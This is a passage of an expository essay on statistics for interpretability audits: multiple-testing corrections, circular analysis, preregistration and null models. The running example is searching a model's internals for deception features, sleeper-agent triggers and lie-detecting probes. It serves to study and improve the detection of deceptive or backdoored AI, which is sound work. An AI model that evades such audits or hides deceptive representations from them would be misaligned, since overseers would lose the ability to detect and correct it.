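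Their procedure controls this expected share, the FDR, at a level $q$ that the auditor chooses. The auditor first calculates a p-value for every feature and sorts them from smallest to largest. The threshold for the $k$-th smallest p-value is $kq/m$, so the smallest is compared with $q/m$ and the second smallest with $2q/m$. The auditor then finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at or below its threshold, and reports the features with the $k$ smallest p-values, even if some of those p-values are above their own thresholds.

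This works because, when the auditor reports every feature with a p-value up to $kq/m$, each irrelevant feature has a probability of $kq/m$ of being included. There are at most $m$ irrelevant features, so the expected number of false findings is at most $kq$, which is a share $q$ of the $k$ findings. This isn't quite a proof, since $k$ depends on the data, but Benjamini and Hochberg prove the result for independent tests.

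They apply the procedure to a trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients on 15 outcomes. The four smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019 and 0.0095. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/15 = 0.0033, so three outcomes pass. Under their procedure with $q$ = 5%, the threshold for the fourth p-value is 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.0133, so it passes too, but none of the later ones do. The fourth outcome was mortality. The doctors who ran the trial had based part of their conclusion on it without correcting for the other 14 outcomes.

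The gain in power depends on how many real effects there are. In the SAE example with 10 real features, finding 8 of them at an FDR of 5% takes a threshold of about 4.2 standard errors and about 4.1 times as much data as a single test, compared with 4.9 times for Bonferroni. If 1,000 of the features were real, the threshold would fall to about 3.0 and the data requirement to 2.4 times. An auditor looking for one hidden mechanism in a mostly healthy model will therefore gain little power from the procedure. It still limits false alarms about a model with nothing wrong in it. If no feature is real, every reported feature is a false discovery, so keeping the FDR at 5% limits the chance of reporting anything to 5%.

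The original proof requires independent features, and SAE features are not independent. A stricter version allows arbitrary correlations by dividing $q$ by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$. For 32,768 features this sum is about 11, which would make the procedure stricter than Bonferroni when only a handful of features are real.

### Combinations cost far more than lists

A search over circuits has many more candidates to test, because the number of subsets of a network's connections grows exponentially with the number of connections. A network diagram with 1,000 connections (edges) contains $2^{1000}$ possible circuits. The natural logarithm of that number is about 693, so the Bonferroni threshold is close to $\sqrt{2\times 693}$, or about 37 standard errors. Testing all the candidates would take about 230 times as much data as testing one circuit named in advance. Doubling the number of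 edges doubles the data requirement, a much larger increase than from doubling the number of items in a plain list.

The threshold of 37 is higher than it has to be because Bonferroni adds up the false-alarm probabilities as if no two false alarms ever happened together. But two circuits that share 499 of their 500 edges get nearly the same score on any dataset, so when one is a false alarm, the other usually is too.

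As a simple model, suppose each edge has an independent standard normal score, and a circuit's score is the sum over its edges divided by the square root of their number. If the scores are pure noise, the highest-scoring of the $2^{1000}$ circuits consists of every edge that scores above about 0.6. It has roughly 270 edges and a score of about 20. Because this score varies randomly, the threshold must be about 21 to keep the false-positive rate at 5%. Meeting that threshold still requires almost 80 times as much data as testing a single circuit.

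Partial knowledge of the circuit's shape helps more. If the auditor assumes the circuit has at most 10 edges, about $2.7\times10^{23}$ candidates remain. The Bonferroni threshold falls to about 10.4, and the data requirement falls to 20 times that of a single test. In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) describe it as a central lesson of their field that the number of dimensions is rarely the obstacle, because structure such as sparsity can make inference possible even when variables outnumber observations.

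Computation is another obstacle. Scoring $2.7\times10^{23}$ circuits at a million per second would take more than eight billion years. Sometimes there is a shortcut, such as sorting the edges by score in the simple model, but there may not be one if the edges matter only in combination. In the planted clique problem, the task is to find a group of nodes in a random network that are all connected to one another. For groups of intermediate size, the data contain enough information to find the group, but nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it, and researchers widely believe that none exists. A researcher who already has a candidate group can check it almost instantly.

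### What the auditor knew beforehand

The false-positive rate gives the probability of a positive result if the hypothesis is false. Most people would rather know the reverse, the probability that the hypothesis is false given a positive result, and this also depends on how plausible the hypothesis was to begin with. If a share $\pi$ of the hypotheses that an auditor tests are true, then the share of positive findings that are true is

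$$\frac{\pi\,(1-\beta)}{\pi\,(1-\beta) + (1-\pi)\,\alpha},$$

where $1-\beta$ is the power and $\alpha$ is the significance level. The numerator counts the true hypotheses that pass, and the second term in the denominator counts the false ones.

For the SAE, $\pi$ is 10/32,768, and with 80% power and a 5% level the formula gives the earlier figure of 0.5%. At the same power and level, a hypothesis with a prior probability of one half has a 0.4/(0.4 + 0.025), or about 94%, probability of being true after a positive result. In terms of odds, a positive result multiplies the prior odds by $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, which is 16 here. Even odds therefore become 16 to 1, while odds of 1 to 3,276 become about 1 to 205.

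So part of the targeted test's advantage comes from prior knowledge, which an auditor doesn't gain by writing a hypothesis down in advance. If an auditor picks one of the 32,768 features at random, registers the choice, and runs a single flawless test, the false-positive rate is exactly 5%, but a positive result is still almost certainly a fluke. The prior probability of one half has to come from something like an experiment on a similar model or an understanding of how the training would produce the behaviour.

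The amount of data that this knowledge is worth can also be calculated. For the findings from the full list to be 94% true with 80% power, the auditor has to test each feature at a level of about 1.5 in 100,000, or 4.17 standard errors. This takes 4.1 times as many observations as the single test of the even-odds hypothesis. An auditor with no good hypothesis can make up for it with about four times the data, if they have a list that contains the right feature. (The prior is also a judgment, and a researcher who likes a hypothesis may well put it at one half when it should be one in fifty. The share of true findings would then be about 25%.)

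### Detecting that some feature responds

An auditor might settle for knowing that some feature on the list responds to deception, which can take less data than identifying the feature. *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) develops a test for this, drawing on a story told by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and finds 11 that are significant at the 5% level, but a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

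Tukey suggested treating the number of significant results as a test statistic of its own. If $F_\alpha$ is the fraction of the $m$ tests that are significant at level $\alpha$, the score is

$$\mathrm{HC}_\alpha = \frac{\sqrt m\,(F_\alpha - \alpha)}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}.$$

For the psychologist, this is about −0.4, so there are slightly fewer findings than pure noise would give. Donoho and Jin calculate the score at every level from 0 up to some limit, such as one half, and take the largest. They call the result *higher criticism*. Trying many levels is itself a kind of multiple testing, but the scores at neighbouring levels are so similar that the correction is small. According to simulations in their later review, Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, a 5% false-positive rate requires a threshold of about 3.3 for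 a list of 25,000 tests, and this barely changes for longer lists. (These figures are for a variant that ignores p-values smaller than $1/m$, because the very smallest ones make the original statistic erratic.)

Suppose that 100 of the SAE's 32,768 features respond to deception, each with the same typical score of 2.49. About 8 irrelevant features would score above 3.5 standard errors by chance, and so would about 15 or 16 of the real ones, for a total of about 23. That total is more than five standard deviations above what chance alone would produce, so the auditor can be confident that some features respond to deception. About two thirds of the 23 are real, but the auditor can't reliably tell which ones from the scores. The Bonferroni correction, which tests each feature individually against a stricter threshold, would on average identify only one or two of the hundred.

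With only 10 real features of this strength, higher criticism doesn't help, because the excess stays below one standard deviation at any threshold. Donoho and Jin show that, for very long lists, higher criticism can detect weaker signals than the largest score can when the number of real effects is between about $m^{1/4}$ and $m^{1/2}$, or 13 to 181 for this SAE. With fewer real effects, the largest score does just as well. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has the same limits as the largest score when it is used only to test whether there are any real effects.

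A test like this could help decide whether a model deserves a closer look, but it depends on the individual p-values being right. Donoho and Jin applied it to the activity of 3,571 genes in 38 leukemia patients. When they calculated the p-values from the normal distribution, the overall result had a probability of about 5 in 100,000 under chance. When they instead estimated the effect of chance by shuffling the data, the probability was about 1 in 100. The Bonferroni correction has the same problem, since at 4.67 standard errors even a small departure from the normal distribution can multiply the number of false alarms. Shuffling avoids assuming a normal distribution, but establishing a p-value of 1.5 in a million takes at least 655,000 shuffles.

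### Comparing each feature with a fake copy

Knockoffs are a way to control the FDR without p-values. The researcher generates a fake copy of each feature, called a *knockoff*, without looking at the labels. Each knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as the original does. A feature counts as a finding only if it predicts the labels clearly better than its knockoff.

Enkhbayar applied this method to the SAE for Pythia-70M, with 4,096 sentences from film reviews that people had labelled as positive or negative. A logistic regression received 512 features along with their 512 knockoffs and learned to predict the label. The regression includes a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. The statistic for feature $j$ is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight:

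$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|.$$

For a feature unrelated to sentiment, the original and the copy are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with $W_j$ at or below $-t$ is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant features have $W_j$ at or above $t$. The threshold is the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

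With $q$ = 10%, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 features passed. At most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower. If the assumptions hold, about 13 of the 129 may be false findings.

One of these assumptions is doubtful. A valid knockoff requires the joint distribution of all the features, and Enkhbayar substituted a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. SAE features are not Gaussian, because they are exactly zero on many texts. One of the strongest findings was a feature active on only 5.2% of the sentences, but a Gaussian copy of it would be nonzero on practically all of them. The original and the copy are therefore not interchangeable, so the true FDR could be higher than 10%.

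Enkhbayar also concludes that about a quarter of the features carry information about sentiment and three quarters do not. The claim about the three quarters doesn't follow, because the method limits false findings but not misses, and a feature weakly linked to sentiment can easily fall short of the threshold.

For a safety audit, the more serious problem is that Enkhbayar analyzed only the 512 features with the highest average activation and left out the other 98% of the SAE. This doesn't invalidate the error rate, since the selection didn't use the labels, and some reduction was unavoidable because 4,096 sentences are too few to estimate the correlations among 32,768 features. But as Enkhbayar acknowledges, the filter may discard rare features that matter. A feature that responds only to a sleeper agent's trigger would have a very low average activation on ordinary text and would be among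 the first discarded.

The filter also cuts the data requirement by less than a third. Under the Bonferroni correction, shortening the list from 32,768 features to 512 lowers the threshold only from 4.67 to 3.73 standard errors. An auditor who can test features one by one has little reason to filter any out first.

### What belongs on the list

All these calculations assume the list already exists, but an auditor first has to choose what kind of unit to list. The main alternative to SAE features is the network's *neurons*, the units inside each layer that each compute one number. Researchers had largely moved away from neurons because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things, but in late 2026 several groups argued that this had been a mistake.

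In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting strong positive and strong negative activations separately. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as a single job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested a related model more formally. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features.

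Switching to neurons can make the list much longer. In November, *The Residual Stream* (2026), the blog of Neuronpedia, a website that publishes data on models' internals, announced a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models. But lengthening the list adds little to the amount of data needed. Even if an auditor tested all 8.6 million at once, the Bonferroni threshold would be 5.7 standard errors, and the auditor would need 6.9 times as much data as for a single test.

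If a concept's signal is spread equally over $k$ uncorrelated units instead of concentrated in one, each unit's score rises by only $1/\sqrt k$ as much, and testing the units one at a time takes $k$ times as much data. With the 32,768-item list and a signal spread over eight units, this takes 8 × 4.9, or about 39, times as much data as a single test with the right direction. That is slightly more than the omnibus test needs without a list.

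The evidence on whether concepts are spread over many neurons is mixed. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study from November, that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. A neuron can therefore have a clear meaning while carrying only a small part of the signal an auditor is looking for.

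Larger models may make this worse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a critical reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measures how many neurons a model has to keep for each token to prevent its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, that number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, although the share of neurons falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. These neurons serve the model's predictions as a whole, so the count does not show how many of them represent any one concept, such as deception.

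An auditor who can't decide whether to test neurons or features can test both. Adding 32,768 neurons to the 32,768 features raises the data requirement from 4.9 to 5.2 times that of a single test. This small increase is worthwhile if only one of the lists turns out to contain a unit dedicated to the concept.

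## When the hypothesis was chosen after looking at the data

The Bonferroni correction works only if the auditor knows how many tests to correct for. That number is obvious for a list of 32,768 features but often unclear for a single hypothesis, because a hypothesis such as "this model represents deception as a direction" leaves most of the test unspecified. The auditor must also pick a layer, decide which tokens to read and how to combine them, define what counts as deception, and set an alarm threshold. If the auditor makes any of these choices after seeing how the options score on the test data, the test becomes a search over those options.

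### How many tests one probing study contains

In a model with 80 layers, such as Llama 3.3 70B, a short list of ordinary options already gives thousands of versions of the same test:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | any | 80 |
| Tokens and pooling | last token; average over the answer; average without the last five tokens; maximum over the answer | 4 |
| Type of probe | difference of means; logistic regression with a weak or a strong penalty | 3 |
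| Label | the model had instructions to deceive; the statement is false | 2 |
| Training texts | factual statements; role-played dialogues | 2 |

These multiply to 3,840 combinations. Three possible alarm thresholds make it 11,520, although the threshold doesn't affect the AUROC.

Researchers differ on these points. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight published linear probes and finds that they differ most in their training data. Some of their developers call them deception probes, although the training effectively taught them to detect lies. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces an earlier deception probe at layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B and scores every token of the response. For its own questions to Chinese models, it reads only the last token, and for Qwen3 32B it uses layer 47, chosen after a sweep over layers and instructions.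 Such a sweep is legitimate if the reported score comes from data that wasn't used in the sweep.

A single choice, such as which contexts to train a probe on, can reverse the result. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), truth probes trained only on contexts where the model complied had an AUROC near zero at the final layer, meaning they ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. Probes trained on a mix of compliant and deceptive contexts had an AUROC of 1.000 at the same layer.

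### The best of 80 useless layers

Suppose an auditor has 50 texts in which the model deceives and 50 in which it doesn't, along with one probe per layer, trained on other texts. Suppose also that none of the 80 probes carries any information about deception. Each AUROC then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2+1}{12\,n_1 n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{101}{30{,}000}} \approx 0.058.$$

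If the auditor had named one layer beforehand, an AUROC above 0.595 would count as a finding at the 5% level. With 80 independent layers, there is a 98% chance that at least one exceeds 0.595 by luck. The best of 80 standard normal scores averages 2.43, so the best layer's AUROC averages 0.5 + 2.43 × 0.058, or about 0.64. If the auditor reported that layer as the only test, its p-value would be about 0.008. Keeping the false-positive rate at 5% across all 80 layers would require a threshold of about 0.69. If all 3,840 combinations were independent, the best AUROC would average 0.71.

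Real layers are correlated because each one adds its output to the activation it receives. Neighbouring layers therefore contain mostly the same numbers and rank the texts in nearly the same order, which gives the auditor fewer separate chances to be lucky. If the 80 layers behaved like 10 independent ones, the best would average about 0.59, and if they were all identical it would average 0.50. Correlation also makes flukes look more convincing. When one layer scores well by chance, its neighbours tend to as well, so noise can produce a smooth curve that peaks in the middle of the network and looks like a real effect.

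These figures assume that the auditor trained the probes on other texts, because a probe can fit its training texts perfectly when it has more dimensions than there are texts. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) fitted a probe with 4,096 dimensions to 26 data points. The fit was perfect at every layer, so it could not be used to choose among them.

An auditor can also run a hidden search while computing only one test. Suppose the auditor plots the activations, notices that the two groups look separate at layer 31, and tests only that layer. If the noise had been different, the auditor would have tested another layer. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) summarizes the argument that choices that depend on the data can invalidate a p-value even if the researcher ran only one test.

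Finding circuits involves even more choices than training probes. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) combined the options for seven analyst choices on one well-studied task in GPT-2 small, taking every option from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 analyses that ran, 7,561 returned a circuit. Fixed code then turned each circuit into a statement about where in the network the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers.

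Part of this disagreement comes from circuits of different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers, the statements still differed in 27% of pairs, against 38% for random circuits. The circuits therefore carry some information about the model, but an analyst who tried several settings could choose between contradictory conclusions. (The study covers one small model and one task.)

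### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists confronted the same problem around 2009. A brain scan measures activity in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and researchers usually analyze only some of them in detail. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) uses the term "double dipping" for selecting voxels by a criterion related to the test and then running that test on the same data.

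They demonstrated the effect on scans of people who looked at pictures and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first used all the data to select the voxels that differed between any two conditions. They then split the data, training a classifier on one half and testing it on the other. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy. But the same procedure did equally well on random numbers, because the voxel selection had already used the test half. When they selected the voxels without the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% but remained significant.

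Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. At least 42% contained an analysis of this kind, although the main claims of those papers didn't necessarily depend on it.

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, calculated that correlations between brain scans and personality questionnaires should rarely exceed 0.74, given how unreliable both measures are. Many papers reported values above 0.8, so Vul and colleagues asked the researchers how they had obtained them. In 28 of the 53 articles with replies, the researchers had selected voxels because they correlated with the questionnaire and then reported the correlation in those same voxels. To show how easily this selection produces high correlations, Vul and colleagues correlated the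 temperature at a weather station in Alaska with 3,315 stocks over ten trading days and kept the best matches, which had an average correlation of −0.87.

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but attributed this mostly to small samples combined with strict thresholds. His explanation matters for open-ended search because it also applies to real effects. In the SAE example, a real feature's score averages 2.49 standard errors but has to reach 4.67 to pass the Bonferroni correction, so any such feature that passes will look almost twice as strong as it is. Even after a correct search, an auditor who needs to know an effect's strength has to measure it again on fresh data.

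### Separating the choice from the test

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer using one part of the data and test only that layer on the rest, the *held-out data*. Splitting the 100 texts in half leaves 25 of each kind for the final test and raises its threshold from 0.595 to about 0.64. That is still lower than the 0.69 needed to search all 80 layers with all 100 texts, though the auditor may choose a poor layer when using only half the texts.

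Natarajan and colleagues chose their best all-round deception probe using held-out data, with 25 honest and 25 deceptive samples from each of three datasets. They also reported an "oracle", the probe that did best on each test set. The oracle shows what a perfect choice of probe might achieve, but part of its score is luck, and an auditor without labels could not pick that probe.

*Nested cross-validation* wastes less data. The auditor divides the texts into, say, five groups, sets one aside, chooses the layer using the other four, and scores that layer on the group set aside. The auditor repeats this for each group and averages the scores. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the selection must be redone from scratch in each round. Different rounds may pick different layers, so the average measures how well the whole procedure works rather than how good any one layer is.

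An auditor can also choose the layer and test it on all the data, then calculate how much the selection inflates the result. One way is to shuffle the labels of the 100 texts, rerun the search over all 80 layers, and record the best AUROC. Repeating this a thousand times shows how high the best AUROC gets by luck. This method accounts for the correlation between layers, so the threshold will usually be below 0.69.

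*Selective inference* instead calculates the p-value given that the selection happened. Suppose the layers are independent, the best has an AUROC of 0.64 and the second best has 0.62. The best layer was selected because it scored above 0.62, so the p-value is the probability that a useless layer scoring above 0.62 also scores above 0.64. This is about 41%, compared with the 0.8% that a naive test would give. Kriegeskorte and colleagues wrote that methods for modelling the effect of selection had yet to be developed, and statisticians have since produced many. However, these methods require an exact description of the selection rule, which an auditor who browsed through plots can't provide.

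### Preregistered interpretability studies

Preregistration avoids the problem by fixing the choices in advance. It is not yet routine in interpretability, and Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field has no standard system for auditing experiments. But several studies from 2026 did preregister their analyses.

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested whether language models that give in to peer pressure still represent their original intermediate answer internally. The models answered questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as identifying the country in "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". Scripted peers then unanimously gave a wrong answer. For each of four models, Ni and Zou used a development set to choose the layers, the types of question and the method for reading the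 activations. They committed these choices to a file before running the test set, which shared no intermediate answers with the development set.

The file also recorded compromises, so readers can judge how much they matter. For one model, the original rule would have selected a single layer near the output, so Ni and Zou wrote a new rule using the development data. They also relaxed a validity check that this model would have failed, since it scored 0.28 and the minimum was 0.30.

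In three of the models that gave in, the original intermediate answer ranked among the top 100 decoded tokens 85, 22 and 24 percentage points more often than an unrelated one. In the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was only 3 points. That passed the preregistered significance test, but Ni and Zou call it negligible. They had also preregistered a prediction that their main decoding method would not beat a simpler one for the Gemma model, but it did.

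A preregistered test can also turn out to be bad. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, designed a procedure for deciding whether a model has computed an intermediate value or merely copied its inputs. One step failed a check on a case where the model had certainly computed the value. Merin wrote a replacement, froze its threshold, and judged it only on cases not used to design it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that fixing numerical thresholds beforehand is useful because it prevents a researcher from quietly turning a failed claim into a weaker one that passes.

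Preregistration is harder to verify for language models than for psychology experiments. A psychologist who registers a plan before recruiting participants cannot have seen their answers, but a researcher with a public model could run the whole experiment in an afternoon and then register the hypothesis. A time-stamped file shows when the researcher wrote the plan, but not whether anyone had already looked at the activations.

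### Candidate genes and genome-wide scans

Psychiatric genetics offers a well-documented case in which researchers named their hypotheses in advance but guessed poorly. From the 1990s on, they tested *candidate genes*, chosen because they seemed biologically relevant to a disorder. For depression, the favourite was a gene involved in transporting serotonin. Later, *genome-wide association studies* tested millions of common genetic variants without favouring any. These studies are open-ended searches, so according to the theory they should have been less efficient than testing candidate genes.

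In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, Border and colleagues (2019) examined the 18 genes studied most often in connection with depression. Their preregistered analyses used samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. For 16 of the genes, they could test the variant that had dominated earlier studies. Across eight measures of depression, only one variant passed the significance threshold of 0.05/16, on one measure, and its effect was tiny. None of the variants changed how strongly trauma or poverty affected depression. As a set, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes.

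The earlier studies had been far too small. The strongest variant in a large genome-wide scan changes the odds of depression by only about 4%, and Border and colleagues calculate that a single test would need about 34,100 people to detect it with 80% power. The median sample in a review of 103 gene-environment studies was 345. With 345 people, the power to detect even that strongest variant would be about 6%, barely more than the 5% false-positive rate. By the formula for the share of true findings, a positive result would multiply the prior odds of a real effect by only about 1.2.

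Genome-wide scans use a threshold of 5 in 100 million, which is 5% divided by a million tests. For a variant that a scan has 80% power to detect, a positive result multiplies the prior odds by 16 million. If only one variant in a thousand affects depression, the odds that such a finding is true are about 16,000 to 1. Researchers adopted the strict threshold because they were running so many tests, but it also made up for their not knowing which variants matter. With two-sided tests, searching a million variants takes only about five times as many people as testing one. For the strongest variant, that is roughly 170,000 people, and the scan had more than 480,000.

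Border and colleagues also tried to replicate the 16 strongest findings from that scan in a separate sample. The sample was small for such weak effects, and the researchers expected between two and seven findings to replicate. Three did, compared with the 0.05 or so that chance alone would have produced on average.

Selective reporting probably made the candidate-gene literature worse. In the review of gene-environment studies, 96% of new findings were positive, compared with 27% of attempts to replicate earlier ones. The researchers had also chosen the gene in advance, but not the rest of the hypothesis. When the gene's direct effect failed to replicate, many turned to other variants of the same gene or to interactions with stressful events.

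None of this makes single-hypothesis tests inferior. Border and colleagues ran targeted tests themselves, with enough people to get a clear negative answer. Anyone who had correctly guessed the strongest variant could have confirmed it with a fifth of the data a scan needs. The guesses in earlier studies were no better than picking genes at random, and the samples were too small to reveal this.

### When the subject of the study can run again

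An interpretability researcher can often run 34,000 new prompts within hours, whereas geneticists needed years and large collaborations to assemble half a million participants. Interpretability researchers therefore have little excuse for testing a hypothesis about ordinary behaviour with low power, or for reporting a selected result without replicating it. Rare failures in deployment are an exception, because examples of them remain scarce.

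Adding more prompts also doesn't resolve choices that the analyst has left open. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) resampled the prompts 100 times and searched for a circuit again each time. The circuits changed considerably, and they also changed when the researchers varied the method on fixed data. In Mahale's study, the choice of prompts mattered far less than the analyst's other choices. Fixing the random seed that selected the prompts lowered the rate of disagreement only from 73.2% to 73.1%, while fixing the metric for judging circuits lowered it to 59.4%.

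When analyses are quick to rerun, a researcher can try a thousand of them in a morning without reporting the search. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's training, describes a precaution that would rarely be practical in genetics. The researchers trained extra copies of their models from three new random seeds, registered predictions about them, and did not examine the copies until the replication.

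## Testing a claimed mechanism: null models and interventions

A researcher can register a hypothesis, test it on fresh data, beat chance by a wide margin and still be wrong about what the model has learned. Suppose a probe uses a network's activations to classify 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative and gets 75% right, which luck can't explain. The reviews contain words like "wonderful" and "awful", and the probe can use the difference between them in any network that represents different words differently, whether or not training taught the network anything about sentiment. To rule this out, the researcher needs a null model, such as the same network with random weights.

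### A dead salmon and a random network

In a 2009 brain scan, neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The salmon made a good null model because it couldn't judge anything, so the brain activity that appeared in the scan was obviously an error.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which first appeared in December 2025 and has since been revised, describes an experiment in which researchers gave the language model BERT random weights and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some correlations between its activations and the sentiment of the sentences were significant at the 5% level. Those were probably flukes, and a Bonferroni correction should remove them. But a linear probe also classified the sentences by sentiment better than chance, and no such correction will remove that result, because the effect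 is real. Random weights still give each word its own vector, so the average activation over a sentence keeps a rough record of which words it contains.

The researchers turned the comparison with random networks into a formal test. They choose a statistic $T$, such as the probe's accuracy, and measure it on the trained network to get $T_{\text{obs}}$. They then build $B$ null models and repeat the whole analysis on each one, including training a new probe, to get $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value is

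$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network is one more draw from the same population, and its chance of ranking first among $B+1$ networks is at most $1/(B+1)$. This holds for any $B$, so using few null models doesn't cause extra false positives. It only raises the smallest possible p-value, which is 0.048 with twenty random networks and 0.0099 with a hundred.

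Twenty networks are enough to test one named hypothesis. Testing 32,768 features separately with a Bonferroni correction would take as many random networks as a shuffle test would take shuffles, unless the auditor compared only the best score from each network.

### What BERT learned about sentiment and grammar

The researchers tested sentiment probes on 1,000 sentences, comparing trained BERT with 100 random reinitializations of it. The probe on the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but it was not significantly better than the probes on the random networks at any layer. Its lead over them grew in the later layers, so a larger experiment might detect a difference there.

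They also trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, on 500 sentences. Only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks. The other layers also contain grammatical information, but much of it is available from the words themselves and remains after a pass through random layers, so a probe can read it without the model having computed it.

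A third experiment used a null model that kept more of what the network had learned. The task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The null model had random layers but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced that share to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the end of the network, the trained layers were ahead of the random ones by about 25 standard deviations. The model therefore builds on the geographic information in its embeddings, but comparing it only with guessing would have attributed all of that information to its layers.

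The choice of null model determines which other explanation a researcher can rule out:

| Null model | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The result is luck or overfitting |
| All weights random | The text and the architecture are enough |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The word vectors already contain the information |
| One layer random | The rest of the network is enough without that layer's training |
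| Partly trained checkpoint | Earlier training was already enough |

Another option is to rotate the activations at random. This mixes the neurons together, so it is a good check on claims about individual neurons. It is useless for testing most linear probes, which work equally well after a rotation.

An auditor who only needs a working detector can often skip these comparisons. If a probe reliably detects deception, it doesn't matter much whether the information came from the word vectors or a later layer. But claiming that a model has learned to represent something requires a null model, such as the base model on which Anthropic's sleeper-agent detector failed.

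### Readable features in networks that learned nothing

Researchers often judge an SAE by how well short descriptions fit its features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this measure distinguishes trained networks from random ones. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote descriptions for 100 features from each SAE, then judged from each description alone whether the marked tokens in a text were the ones that activated the feature.

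In many settings, the descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. The gap was clearest in the smallest model and narrowed in larger ones. As a control, the researchers ran the trained models with a new random vector for every occurrence of a word, and the scores dropped nearly to chance. High scores therefore require consistent word vectors but not training.

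Most features in random networks responded to a single token or a handful of them, which makes them easy to describe, while features in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues conclude only that the average score can't show that SAEs find something in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing there.

So in an open-ended search, a clear description of a feature is weak evidence that the model learned the concept. A feature for the word "poison" could appear in an untrained network, but a feature that responds to plans to poison someone, in several wordings that share no telltale word, would be much less likely to appear there.

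### Running a circuit on its own

To test whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, a researcher replaces the activations outside it, for example with zeros or with activations from a similar prompt that lacks the crucial information. Given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", the model should continue with a number above 73. Changing 1973 to 1901 removes that constraint. The circuit is sufficient if the model still continues with a number above 73 when the circuit receives the original prompt and everything outside it receives the altered one.

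Researchers can easily test a larger circuit than the one they claim. Many keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, even when they have named only some of them. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the named connections.

### Swapping a single variable

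Ablation tests where a computation happens. To test what the computation is, a researcher can propose an algorithm with an intermediate variable and then change that variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) do this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* for sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". One possible algorithm first determines whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name.

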